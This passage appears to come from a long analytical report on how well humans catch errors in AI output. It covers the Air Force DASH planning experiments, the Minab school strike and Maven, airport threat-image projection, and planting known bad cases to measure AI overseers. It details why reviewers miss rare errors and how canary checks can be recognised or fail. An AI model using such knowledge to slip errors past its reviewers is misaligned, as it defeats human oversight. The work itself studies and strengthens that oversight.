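The left side is the chance that a draft contains an error and she misses it. The right side doesn't depend on q, so a more accurate AI saves her time but lets the same number of errors through. Once q falls below the value on the right, she should stop checking altogether.

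In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so errors escape in 0.85% of drafts. The reviewer misses about 8% of errors if the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, but 42% if it is wrong in 2%. Using her time sensibly can therefore lead her to miss a larger share of errors when they are rarer. If c, the minutes lost to an escaped error, were 600,000 instead, she should spend about 24 minutes on each draft even when only one in 1,000 is wrong, and would then miss fewer than 1% of the errors.

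The model assumes that enough searching will eventually expose any error. This is optimistic, because some programmers had the evidence in front of them and misread it.

Lijo tested part of the model with an AI reviewer that checked briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Lijo controlled the error rate, but the result is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

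The experiment in which Anthropic's paid testers stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands that appeared late in a session comes closest to testing a rare danger. Each session contained one dangerous command, so for a tester who had already answered 50 requests, that command was at most one request in 51, or just under 2%. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands often.

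None of these studies measured how often people catch bad work when the share of bad work is known to be 1% or less. One obstacle is the reviewing time required. To observe how people handle 100 bad plans, an experimenter needs 200 reviews if half the plans are bad, but 10,000 if 1% are. At ten minutes per review, that is about 33 hours of work in the first case and nearly 1,700 in the second.

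## Military approval of AI-generated plans and targets

Military staffs may soon review more AI plans than any experiment could practically include. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test how fast software can produce such plans. The second and third experiments are the most relevant to review because they compared the quality of human and machine plans as well as the speed of planning.

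### Ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH-2, seven teams had two weeks to build software that chose the best available weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff using ordinary methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. The general expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

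The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". The two descriptions are compatible if the human plans also contained errors. In one case, a single change to the algorithm could have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

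Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review those for one problem. In practice she would look at a handful near the top of the list, so the software's ranking would determine which solutions she saw.

### The best machine against stressed planners

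DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took around 19 minutes to produce a course of action, while the machines took less than a minute.

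The comparison favoured the machines in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text so that its software could use them.

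The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, whereas the 48% is for the human planners as a group. Neither article gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans used to calculate either percentage. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

Faster planning also makes review look slow. If a machine writes a plan in one minute and an officer checks it for ten, the work takes 11 minutes instead of 19, and nearly all of that time is checking. A commander who wants more speed can get it only by shortening the check.

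### What "viable" measures

Neither account of DASH-3 defines "viable" precisely. Ohlund said the software considered risk, fuel, time limits, routes and the mix of forces, among other things, and the plans had to fit the commander's intent. A viable plan is therefore roughly one that the available forces could carry out and that makes tactical sense.

A viable plan can still be catastrophic, for example if it gives an aircraft enough fuel, the right weapon and a safe route to bomb a building full of children. A plan that leaves a tanker aircraft short of fuel is not viable, but it may cause only an hour's delay if someone notices the problem before take-off. Two systems that each write 10,000 plans, 9,700 of them viable, would both score 97% for viability, even if one wrote no catastrophic plans and the other wrote ten that were all viable.

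A small test couldn't establish the rate of catastrophes even if the judges had looked for them. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) during DASH-3, which is encouraging about common errors but doesn't rule out an error that occurs once in 10,000 plans. The simulation also included weather only through effects that people entered by hand, such as an airfield closure, so it did not fully test for the kind of error seen in DASH-2.

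A plan can also be viable and lawful but unwise, such as a strike that alienates a country whose support a peace settlement needs. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all.

The study's most important limit is that the participants and the software worked from the same briefing, and the scoring could not penalise a plan for relying on it. A real target list may contain a building that has changed use, and even a planner who reasons perfectly from that list will plan to attack it.

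### Overruling a better planner

Suppose an officer whose own plans are viable 48% of the time reviews a plan from a machine whose plans are viable 97% of the time, and she must either accept it or substitute her own. Her own plan has a 52% chance of failing, so she should substitute it only if she thinks the machine's plan is more than 52% likely to fail. Before she reads the machine's plan, that chance is 3%. To raise it to 52%, she needs evidence about 35 times as likely to come from an unviable plan as from a viable one, and an odd-looking route would rarely be strong enough evidence.

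The calculation changes if she can send the plan back and get another machine plan within a minute. The replacement also has a 97% chance of being viable, so even a moderate suspicion justifies the request. An organisation can therefore make it easier for reviewers to object by letting them reject a plan without writing a better one.

The reviewer's weakness as a planner matters even less when she objects that the target may be a school, because she is then proposing to wait or cancel and doesn't need to calculate fuel better than the software. DASH-3 measured how well people wrote plans under pressure, not how well they could find a fatal error in someone else's plan.

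Her colleagues may not make that distinction. If she delays an attack and the target turns out to be military, they can point to a machine with twice her success rate. The experiment increased operators' trust. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began as a sceptic, but her trust grew because some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation. It is reasonable to trust useful drafts more, but that trust may also lead to automation complacency when the drafts improve and the remaining errors lie in the data.

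### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports, including Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), give a death toll of at least 168. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

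The US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility, but the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In March, a US official and another person familiar with the targeting told the Washington Post that a preliminary investigation pointed to the US military. They thought the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list (Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

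The military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data to identify possible targets. Bloomberg investigated its role in September, drawing on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of the findings, military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

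Those specialists were part of a wider effort to give commanders information that a target database might lack. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that American forces had come to rely on several intelligence sources, advice on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation that a target was military before it was approved. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Pentagon ended its main civilian-protection programme in 2025. That programme called for real-time maps of where civilians were. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year, but nobody can know whether they would have saved this school.

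### How the wrong label survived

People inside the military apparently had the information to correct the record. Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site, but colleagues missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share data properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and information about the school was public. But a reviewer who didn't compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the label, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison.

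According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to verify old intelligence again, but senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Staff who trusted the software too much, as Bloomberg found, might still ignore its warnings when in a hurry, because accepting a recommendation and dismissing a warning both save time.

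Reviewers had a lot of material to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the Iran war, and that each target came with a large amount of intelligence, some of it years old. Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

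None of these accounts gives the time a person spent approving a single target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure the time spent on each, because many people work in parallel and much of the review takes place before the first launch. Ten minutes per target would total 167 hours, which 21 people could work in one eight-hour shift. An hour per target would take 125 people. Careful review at that scale is expensive, but a large military could afford the staff.

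### Whether approval amounts to control

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon says that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab, but the Pentagon has not published who approved the target or what that person saw.

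The witnesses and the Pentagon could both be right. A commander may have full authority to refuse a strike, but if she sees only a record that labels a school as a base, the label largely determines her decision, and her approval does nothing to prevent the harm.

Officials also differ over how much the software does. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified the highest-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If software ranks a list and people approve the top entries, one official may say that the software identifies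 targets and another that people select them.

Summers argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of human oversight at machine speed and must redesign it, starting by agreeing which judgements humans should still make. The argument applies less well to attacks on fixed sites, such as schools. Officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, so they could have checked how such a site was being used well before the war, even if the final approval had to be quick.

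Reviewers had far less time before a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha. During an American raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Nobody could have spent weeks verifying the vehicle, so a safeguard there would have to be a rule for what to do when a target can't be verified in time.

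### Central Command's changes

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also receive more information from public sources about civilian activity, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

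The public information may help most, because it can expose errors in a military database. But more flags are useful only if people act on them, and if CNN's sources are right, officials ignored warnings before the strike. The published description leaves unclear whether an unresolved flag now blocks approval or only appears on the screen.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst may resolve a flag for one strike while the wrong label remains in the source, where it could mislead the next reviewer. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to another deadly error.

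### One miss without a count

Reviewers missed the school at Minab, but there is no published count of the mislabeled civilian sites they caught. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. That figure is not the number of approvals, since one target may need several strikes, and it leaves out every target that reviewers rejected. The public record would look the same if reviewers had stopped 19 of 20 civilian sites with military labels, a catch rate of 95%, or if the school had been the only such site, a catch rate of zero.

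Reviewers may also have missed errors that nobody has identified. The deaths of more than 100 children drew reporters and UN investigators to Minab, but a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never be discovered. Shabibi's analysis of early Maven use in Somalia found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm, but the military keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted in Iraq and Syria. Without such figures, researchers can't easily separate the software's effect from changes in where and how often American forces attacked.

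The case is weak evidence for a vigilance decrement specifically. The strike came on the first day of the war, and there is no public information on how long the reviewers had been working when they approved the target. Stale data could have caused the error without any lapse of attention, because a fresh and careful officer who saw only the wrong label would probably have approved the strike too. Haste might have led people to ignore warnings to check further. The rarity of bad targets may have contributed if almost everything on the list really was military. Excessive trust in Maven, which Bloomberg's sources described, may also have contributed, but those sources were anonymous and spoke after the disaster, when people have reasons to blame the software or one another. None of the accounts suggests that the AI chose the school in order to do harm.

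The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of this. Representative Jason Crow asked in October for its status and a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. No release was known by early December. To show why the reviewers missed the school, the inquiry would need to include what was on their screens, how long they had and how many other targets they rejected. The military could also show the original record to rested, unhurried officers who don't know the case. If they also approved the target, longer reviews of the same record would be unlikely to prevent another strike like the one in Minab.

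## Planting known bad cases

The public record of the Minab strike does not include a catch rate, but an organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by planting cases it knows are bad. It may also hope that the planted cases keep reviewers alert.

In 1964 Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors. Artificial signals improved detection in many laboratory studies of vigilance. Airports now use this method on a large scale through threat-image projection (TIP).

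### How threat-image projection works

TIP begins with a library of X-ray images of weapons. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each. More than half of the images showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared in four images taken from different angles, so each library held only about 250 objects. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

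As a real bag goes through the scanner, the software sometimes picks a weapon at random and merges it into the picture at a random position. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item. What happens next depends on her answer and on whether the software had inserted anything:

- If she reports an inserted weapon, a message confirms the hit, and she has to inspect the same bag again without it.
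- If she fails to report an inserted weapon within a set time, a message says that she missed one.
- If she reports something when the software had inserted nothing, a message says so, and the bag gets a closer inspection because the threat may be real.
- If she passes an ordinary bag, she gets no message.

The software records the hits and misses. Under European rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a threshold has to take extra training.

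*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a different method for checked luggage. Screeners of checked luggage often work out of sight of the passengers and their bags, so the software can show them complete images of bags that experts have prepared in advance, some with a bomb and some without. This would fail at a cabin-baggage checkpoint, because the screener can see that the bag on the belt is not the one on the screen.

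Airports use threat image projection (TIP) to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure how well each of them detects weapons. The monitoring may also discourage inattention. The evidence is stronger for some of these uses than for others.

### Making threats less rare

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the most successful one. After 300 practice images, half of which contained a threat, participants searched 1,000 images of luggage without feedback. Of these, 2% contained a threat. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among the 1,000. Half the images in each burst contained a threat, and participants got feedback on every answer during the bursts.

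The bursts removed the effect, since participants missed no larger a share of the threats when threats were rare than during the bursts. Participants also made more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made them more willing to report a threat. The bursts also gave them 40% more images to search. Counting the bursts, about 16% of all images contained a threat, many times the usual rate for TIP.

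Later studies used bursts with people who screen cervical cells for cancer and with newly trained airport officers. Participants again became more willing to object, an effect that carried over to the images after the burst, and this time d′ rose too. (The officers' results have the weakness mentioned earlier, that feedback and frequent threats came together.) *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, reports that prevalence and feedback in one set of images influence decisions about the next. But Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

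Chen and Howe therefore tested planted cases spread evenly through the work. They modelled their experiment on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every image and a third settles disagreements, and asked whether planted cases would be better than the second reading. In one condition, two people searched each image. In the other, only one person did, and the time saved was used to search extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images in advance, as radiologists would have to.

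When the target was a letter T on a noisy background, planting raised hits and probably false alarms. People also searched for longer before deciding that there was no target, an average of 22.8 seconds rather than 13.5. The evidence that planting improved sensitivity was weak, with odds of about 3 to 1 in favour. In a second experiment, the target was a fuzzy disc that looked more like a tumour. Hits rose again, but false alarms almost tripled to around 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

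Only 13 people searched the planted images in each experiment, and most participants were students. Planted cases were also held to a demanding standard, comparison with a second reader, which they roughly matched on sensitivity. The experiments don't show how much planting would add for an organisation that has only one reviewer per plan.

The kind of target also matters. Chen and Howe report that, in the 2007 experiments, people looking for any tool found a rare one more often when another tool appeared frequently. But water bottles shown in 44% of images did not help people find a gun shown in 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, however, only the bursts in the 2007 experiments raised detection of rare targets.

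The evidence is mixed on whether TIP's usual rate is high enough to help. Fleck and Mitroff's participants still missed many tools at 2% prevalence, which suggests that raising prevalence to that level leaves much of the problem unsolved. But players of the smartphone game found most of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If real screeners resemble those players, inserting a weapon into even one in 50 bags could make a large difference.

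### Giving feedback

Feedback after every answer can worsen the low-prevalence effect, as Caruso and colleagues found, probably because most of it confirms that nothing was there.

TIP tells a screener nothing when she correctly passes an ordinary bag, so a larger share of her feedback is about weapons she found or missed. Two experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe suggest that this should help. Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that some of their correct "no" answers were misses, and the participants became more willing to report targets and found more of them. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in their feedback after each block of simulated mammograms, which reversed the usual effect and made people too ready to report cancer. An employer that lied to its reviewers this way would soon lose their trust, but planted cases give it real misses to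 report.

But TIP also shows the screener a message when she reports a weapon that the software didn't insert. If she gets that message for most of her reports on ordinary bags, she may become more reluctant to report. No one has measured which influence is stronger at a checkpoint. It is also unclear how long the effect of a reminder lasts. The programmers who had just seen a coding agent fail visibly seemed to check better on the next task, but perhaps not on the one after.

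### Measuring individual screeners

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck, because the software may give her easy images and a colleague hard ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Researchers can estimate how reliable individual scores are by splitting each person's results in two and checking whether people who do well in one half also do well in the other.

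Hofer and Schwaninger found that hit rates were an unreliable measure of individual cabin baggage screeners' performance. They followed 333 screeners for seven months at an airport that inserted a weapon into one bag in 50. Screeners' hit rates on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33, and their hit rates in successive periods correlated at 0.58 at most. Most screeners scored close to the maximum, which left little room for differences between them. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, who got harder images and one planted bag in 30, the correlation between odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

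The prepared images probably helped, because a given bomb always appeared in the same bags and in the same position. Half of the planted bags were harmless, so the airport could measure false alarms. Cabin screeners can't be scored that way, since a report about an ordinary bag may be correct. Individual cabin screeners reported from 0% to 19% of ordinary bags, so some may have had high hit rates simply because they reported so many bags.

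Buser and colleagues had much more data, about 1.2 million inserted weapons and 728 screeners over four years. They confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of cases. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, required an average of 125 inserted weapons per screener. Doubling that number would raise reliability to about 0.82 (1.4 ÷ 1.7). Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, which required an average of 214 inserted weapons.

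The test also became less informative over time. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 cases in the first half-year and 189 in the last, as the average hit rate rose to about 90% and screeners' scores became more similar. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons or learned to recognise the cases in the library.

### Deterring inattention

The screeners at that airport knew that TIP was monitoring them. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their results. In theory this makes screeners try harder, because in Yin and colleagues' payment model, a bonus for catching planted errors is enough to make a reviewer work, however rare real errors are.

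The evidence from airports is thin. Deterrence could explain the rise in hit rates over four years, but so could experience, training, better recruitment or familiarity with the images. Scoring screeners only on hits also gives them a reason to report more bags, which takes less effort than searching more carefully.

### Weapons that look artificial

Random insertion can produce X-ray images that no real bag would. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) first interviewed nine screeners, who described bombs that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe and guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide one. The researchers then had 51 other screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 24% of TIP images had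 visible artefacts, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, and about a third had at least one of these faults. The problem was much more common when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

If screeners learn to look for artefacts, they may score well and still miss real weapons. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested how much artefacts help by showing the same images to 83 screeners who had not taken part in the earlier study. Each image appeared with the weapon for some screeners and without it for others. Weapons lying at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, and would have been missed an estimated 6.5 percentage points more often if they had lined up properly. Weapons that seemed to pass through another object were no easier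 to find. Since only about one image in six had a weapon at an odd angle, correcting the angles would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Easy hiding places distorted the results far more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, detection was about ten percentage points lower. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so TIP hit rates probably overstate how often screeners would find real weapons. The study compared existing images instead of adding artefacts to otherwise identical ones, so its estimates depend on how well it accounted for other differences between the images.

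### Tests with real weapons

Airports and governments also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,184 such tests from their airport, all with the item in a bag. Screeners found 79% of the items, fewer than one would expect from their TIP scores.

Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in the covert tests. The difficulty of the test mattered more than the screener, with the odds of success in the hardest tests about an eighth of those in the easiest. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation between TIP and covert test performance in one set of data and none in another.

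That may partly explain why results vary so much. In 2015 an internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security found that airport security failed to stop 95% of dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, but security can also fail to stop an item at the body scanner or during a manual search. The 95% is therefore not comparable to the European airport's 21% as a measure of how well screeners read X-ray images.

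Buser and colleagues argue that TIP can't replace covert tests. A screener who sees weapons only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it inserted nothing. But covert tests are too rare to measure how well an individual screener performs. Screeners in the study averaged about 2.5 covert tests each, compared with more than 1,000 inserted weapons.

None of these studies shows that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. Buser and colleagues showed that it can identify the better screeners, but everyone in their data worked with TIP, so there was no group without it for comparison. To measure its benefit, an airport would have to switch it off at randomly chosen checkpoints for some months and compare covert test results there with those at the other checkpoints. Regulators who already require TIP might be reluctant to allow that. So far, the evidence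 for a benefit comes mainly from laboratory experiments with far more frequent targets.

### From bags to AI plans

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose the same method for people who oversee AI agents. An organisation would plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output. If the overseer missed one, the organisation could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. They point out that this works even when the overseer has not noticed her judgement slipping. That is an advantage, because programmers were confident in code whose defects they had missed.

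The proposal includes no experiment. Anthropic's test of its coding agent shows that planting bad cases can measure detection, but each session had only one planted command, so the test could not show whether repeated planting improves detection.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people try to improve their score on it. A reviewer who fears for her job could reject every plan that looks slightly odd. To detect this, the organisation also needs to measure her false-alarm rate. Some of the planted plans should therefore be ones several experts have examined closely and found sound, an approach suggested by the prepared bags in checked luggage.

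### Writing believable bad plans

Experts can plant a bad plan by writing a complete fictional case in advance or by changing one detail in a real plan, such as the date on a satellite image or the position of a protected building. A fictional case is easier to check and reuse, but an officer who knows the current operation will recognise that the aircraft in it don't exist, just as an airport screener checking cabin bags would notice an image of the wrong bag. Altered plans are therefore better suited to live operations, and fictional cases to advance work on long target lists.

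Altering a plan leaves signs of the editing. The changed paragraph may be in a different style, or a route may no longer match the fuel table. An organisation could test for this by giving experts a mixture of planted and real plans and asking them which are planted. If the experts can tell without finding the danger, so can the reviewers. A planted flaw can also be impossible to detect. If it leaves no trace in anything the reviewer can see or look up, missing it doesn't show whether she was paying attention.

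Planted cases take a lot of work to write. Suppose that 25 reviewers each see 48 planted cases a year, and that an expert needs two days to write and check each case. If all the reviewers can use the same 48 cases, the writing and checking take 96 working days a year. If the reviewers talk to one another, so that each case can be used only once, the organisation needs 1,200 cases a year and about 11 full-time experts to produce them. Airports avoid this work by reusing images. At the airport that supplied the rated images, the average weapon image appeared about 375 times in a year.

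### Withdrawing a plan before anyone acts on it

A missed TIP image harms nobody because the weapon exists only on the screen, but a planted plan that a reviewer approves may go straight to the people or software that carry it out. The organisation therefore needs to keep a list of planted plans where reviewers can't see it, and make a final check of every approved plan against that list before the plan takes effect. If the list is unavailable, no plan should go ahead. Once the reviewer has decided, the organisation should tell her that the case was planted and give her the original plan to review, before colleagues start to rework the false one.

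Even a good safeguard will sometimes let a planted plan through. The 25 reviewers in the earlier example each review 200 plans a month, of which 2% are planted. If they miss a quarter of the planted plans, they approve 300 known bad plans a year. Suppose the final check misses one in 10,000 of these, so that one gets through about every 33 years. If one real plan in 10,000 is catastrophic, and planting raises the share of catastrophic plans that reviewers stop from 50% to 75%, it prevents about 1.5 disasters a year, which easily justifies the risk. But if fewer than about one real plan in 500,000 is catastrophic, planting would cause more disasters than it prevented. The final check therefore has to be more reliable when catastrophic plans are rarer.

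Reviewers may also start to treat alarming plans as tests. An officer who assumes that a plan to strike a hospital was planted may reject it without reporting that the target list is wrong. When she rejects a plan that was not planted, the message should start an inquiry, just as a report on an ordinary bag leads to a closer inspection.

An organisation might want to stop planting bad cases during urgent operations, when review time is short. Its reviewers would soon notice, and their results would then measure only their performance on calmer days.

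### How many planted cases are enough

If one plan in 50 is a planted bad case and a reviewer checks 200 plans a month, she sees four planted cases a month. If she catches three of them, her observed hit rate is 75%, but her true rate could be very different. A reviewer who catches only half of all bad plans would catch at least three out of four in 31% of months.

| Planted cases | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate |
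|---|---|---|
| 4 (one reviewer, one month) | 3 | 30% to 95% |
| 48 (one reviewer, one year) | 36 | 61% to 85% |
| 100 (25 reviewers, one month) | 75 | 66% to 82% |

Comparing reviewers is harder still. If planted plans were as informative as TIP images, a year's 48 cases would give a reliability of about 0.47, so more than half of the variation between reviewers' scores would be chance. Reaching 214 cases would take about four and a half years, by which time the reviewer may have changed jobs. Retraining or moving people after a miss, as proposed, would therefore often single out reviewers who were just unlucky. A break is a sensible response to a single miss because it does little harm if the miss was bad luck, but anything that affects a career needs much more evidence. The results for the whole group, however, are useful within a month.

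One case in 50 may also be too few to keep people alert. Planting one in ten would mean 20 a month for each reviewer, with five times as many cases to write or reuse. Alternatively, a reviewer could begin the day with a burst of ten practice plans, half of them bad, and get feedback on each. These plans would never enter live work, so nobody would need to disguise or withdraw them. In the 2007 experiment, bursts changed how people searched afterwards, even though the feedback made the bursts easy to distinguish from the rest of the task. If the benefit lasts for a few dozen plans, it would cover several days for someone who reviews ten a day, but if it fades with time instead, it might last only a morning. An organisation could find out by comparing how many planted cases its reviewers catch at different intervals after a burst.

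### Harms nobody thought to plant

Experts can plant only the dangers they think of, and practice on those may not carry over to others, just as people did not get better at finding guns when water bottles appeared often. A high overall hit rate could hide this. If 40 of the year's 48 planted cases are fuel errors and eight endanger civilians, a reviewer who catches every fuel error and misses every danger to civilians scores 83%.

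The organisation should therefore report results for each kind of harm separately, and take cases from past accidents as well as from its experts' imagination. It could also keep some kinds of harm out of training and feedback, and plant them only occasionally. If reviewers catch these much less often than the familiar kinds, their skill is not carrying over, and they would probably do badly on a danger nobody had foreseen. Good results on the reserved kinds would be encouraging but not conclusive, since somebody foresaw those too.

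Some errors enter long before the plan reaches the reviewer, as the wrong label on the school in Minab did. A planted plan can test whether a reviewer questions such a label, but not whether analysts would have corrected it or the software flagged it. To test that, the organisation needs something closer to a covert test, in which it plants a false record in the database and everyone downstream works as usual. A false record in a live database could mislead people outside the test, so it should go in a copy of the system that has no connection to real forces.

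## Changing what reaches the reviewer

Planting bad cases is meant to keep a reviewer alert. An organisation can also change the work itself: which plans she sees, how many, who else reads them and what she knows when she starts. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from breast screening, where radiologists read thousands of scans to find a few cancers.

### Sorting plans before review

Suppose software checks 10,000 plans, 10 of them bad, and sends only the suspect ones to a person. It flags 9 of the 10 bad plans (90%) and about 500 of the 9,990 sound ones (5%). The reviewer gets about 509 plans, and the prevalence of bad plans rises from 0.1% to 1.8%. The tenth bad plan goes ahead without anyone reading it.

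A filter multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by

share of bad plans passed on ÷ share of sound plans passed on

Here the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds that a plan is bad from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 55. If only one plan in 10,000 were bad, the same filter would raise prevalence to 0.18%.

Sorting weakens several causes of misses. Fatigue matters less because, at ten minutes a plan, reviewing 509 plans takes 85 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 takes 1,667. Incentives are also less of a problem because the payment needed to sustain an effort of 0.5 in the earlier model of accuracy pay falls from 500 units per correct result to about 28. But only 1.8% of the plans reaching the reviewer are bad, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed about three in ten tools when tools appeared in 2% of searches. For half the reviewed plans to be bad, the filter could let through only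 nine sound ones.

The best cut-off changes too. In the table, a miss counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer uses the best cut-off for the plans she sees.

| | Plans reviewed | Bad plans stopped (of 10) | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, d′ of 2.5 | 10,000 | 6.3 | 150 |
| Filter, d′ of 2.5 | 509 | 8.4 | 78 |
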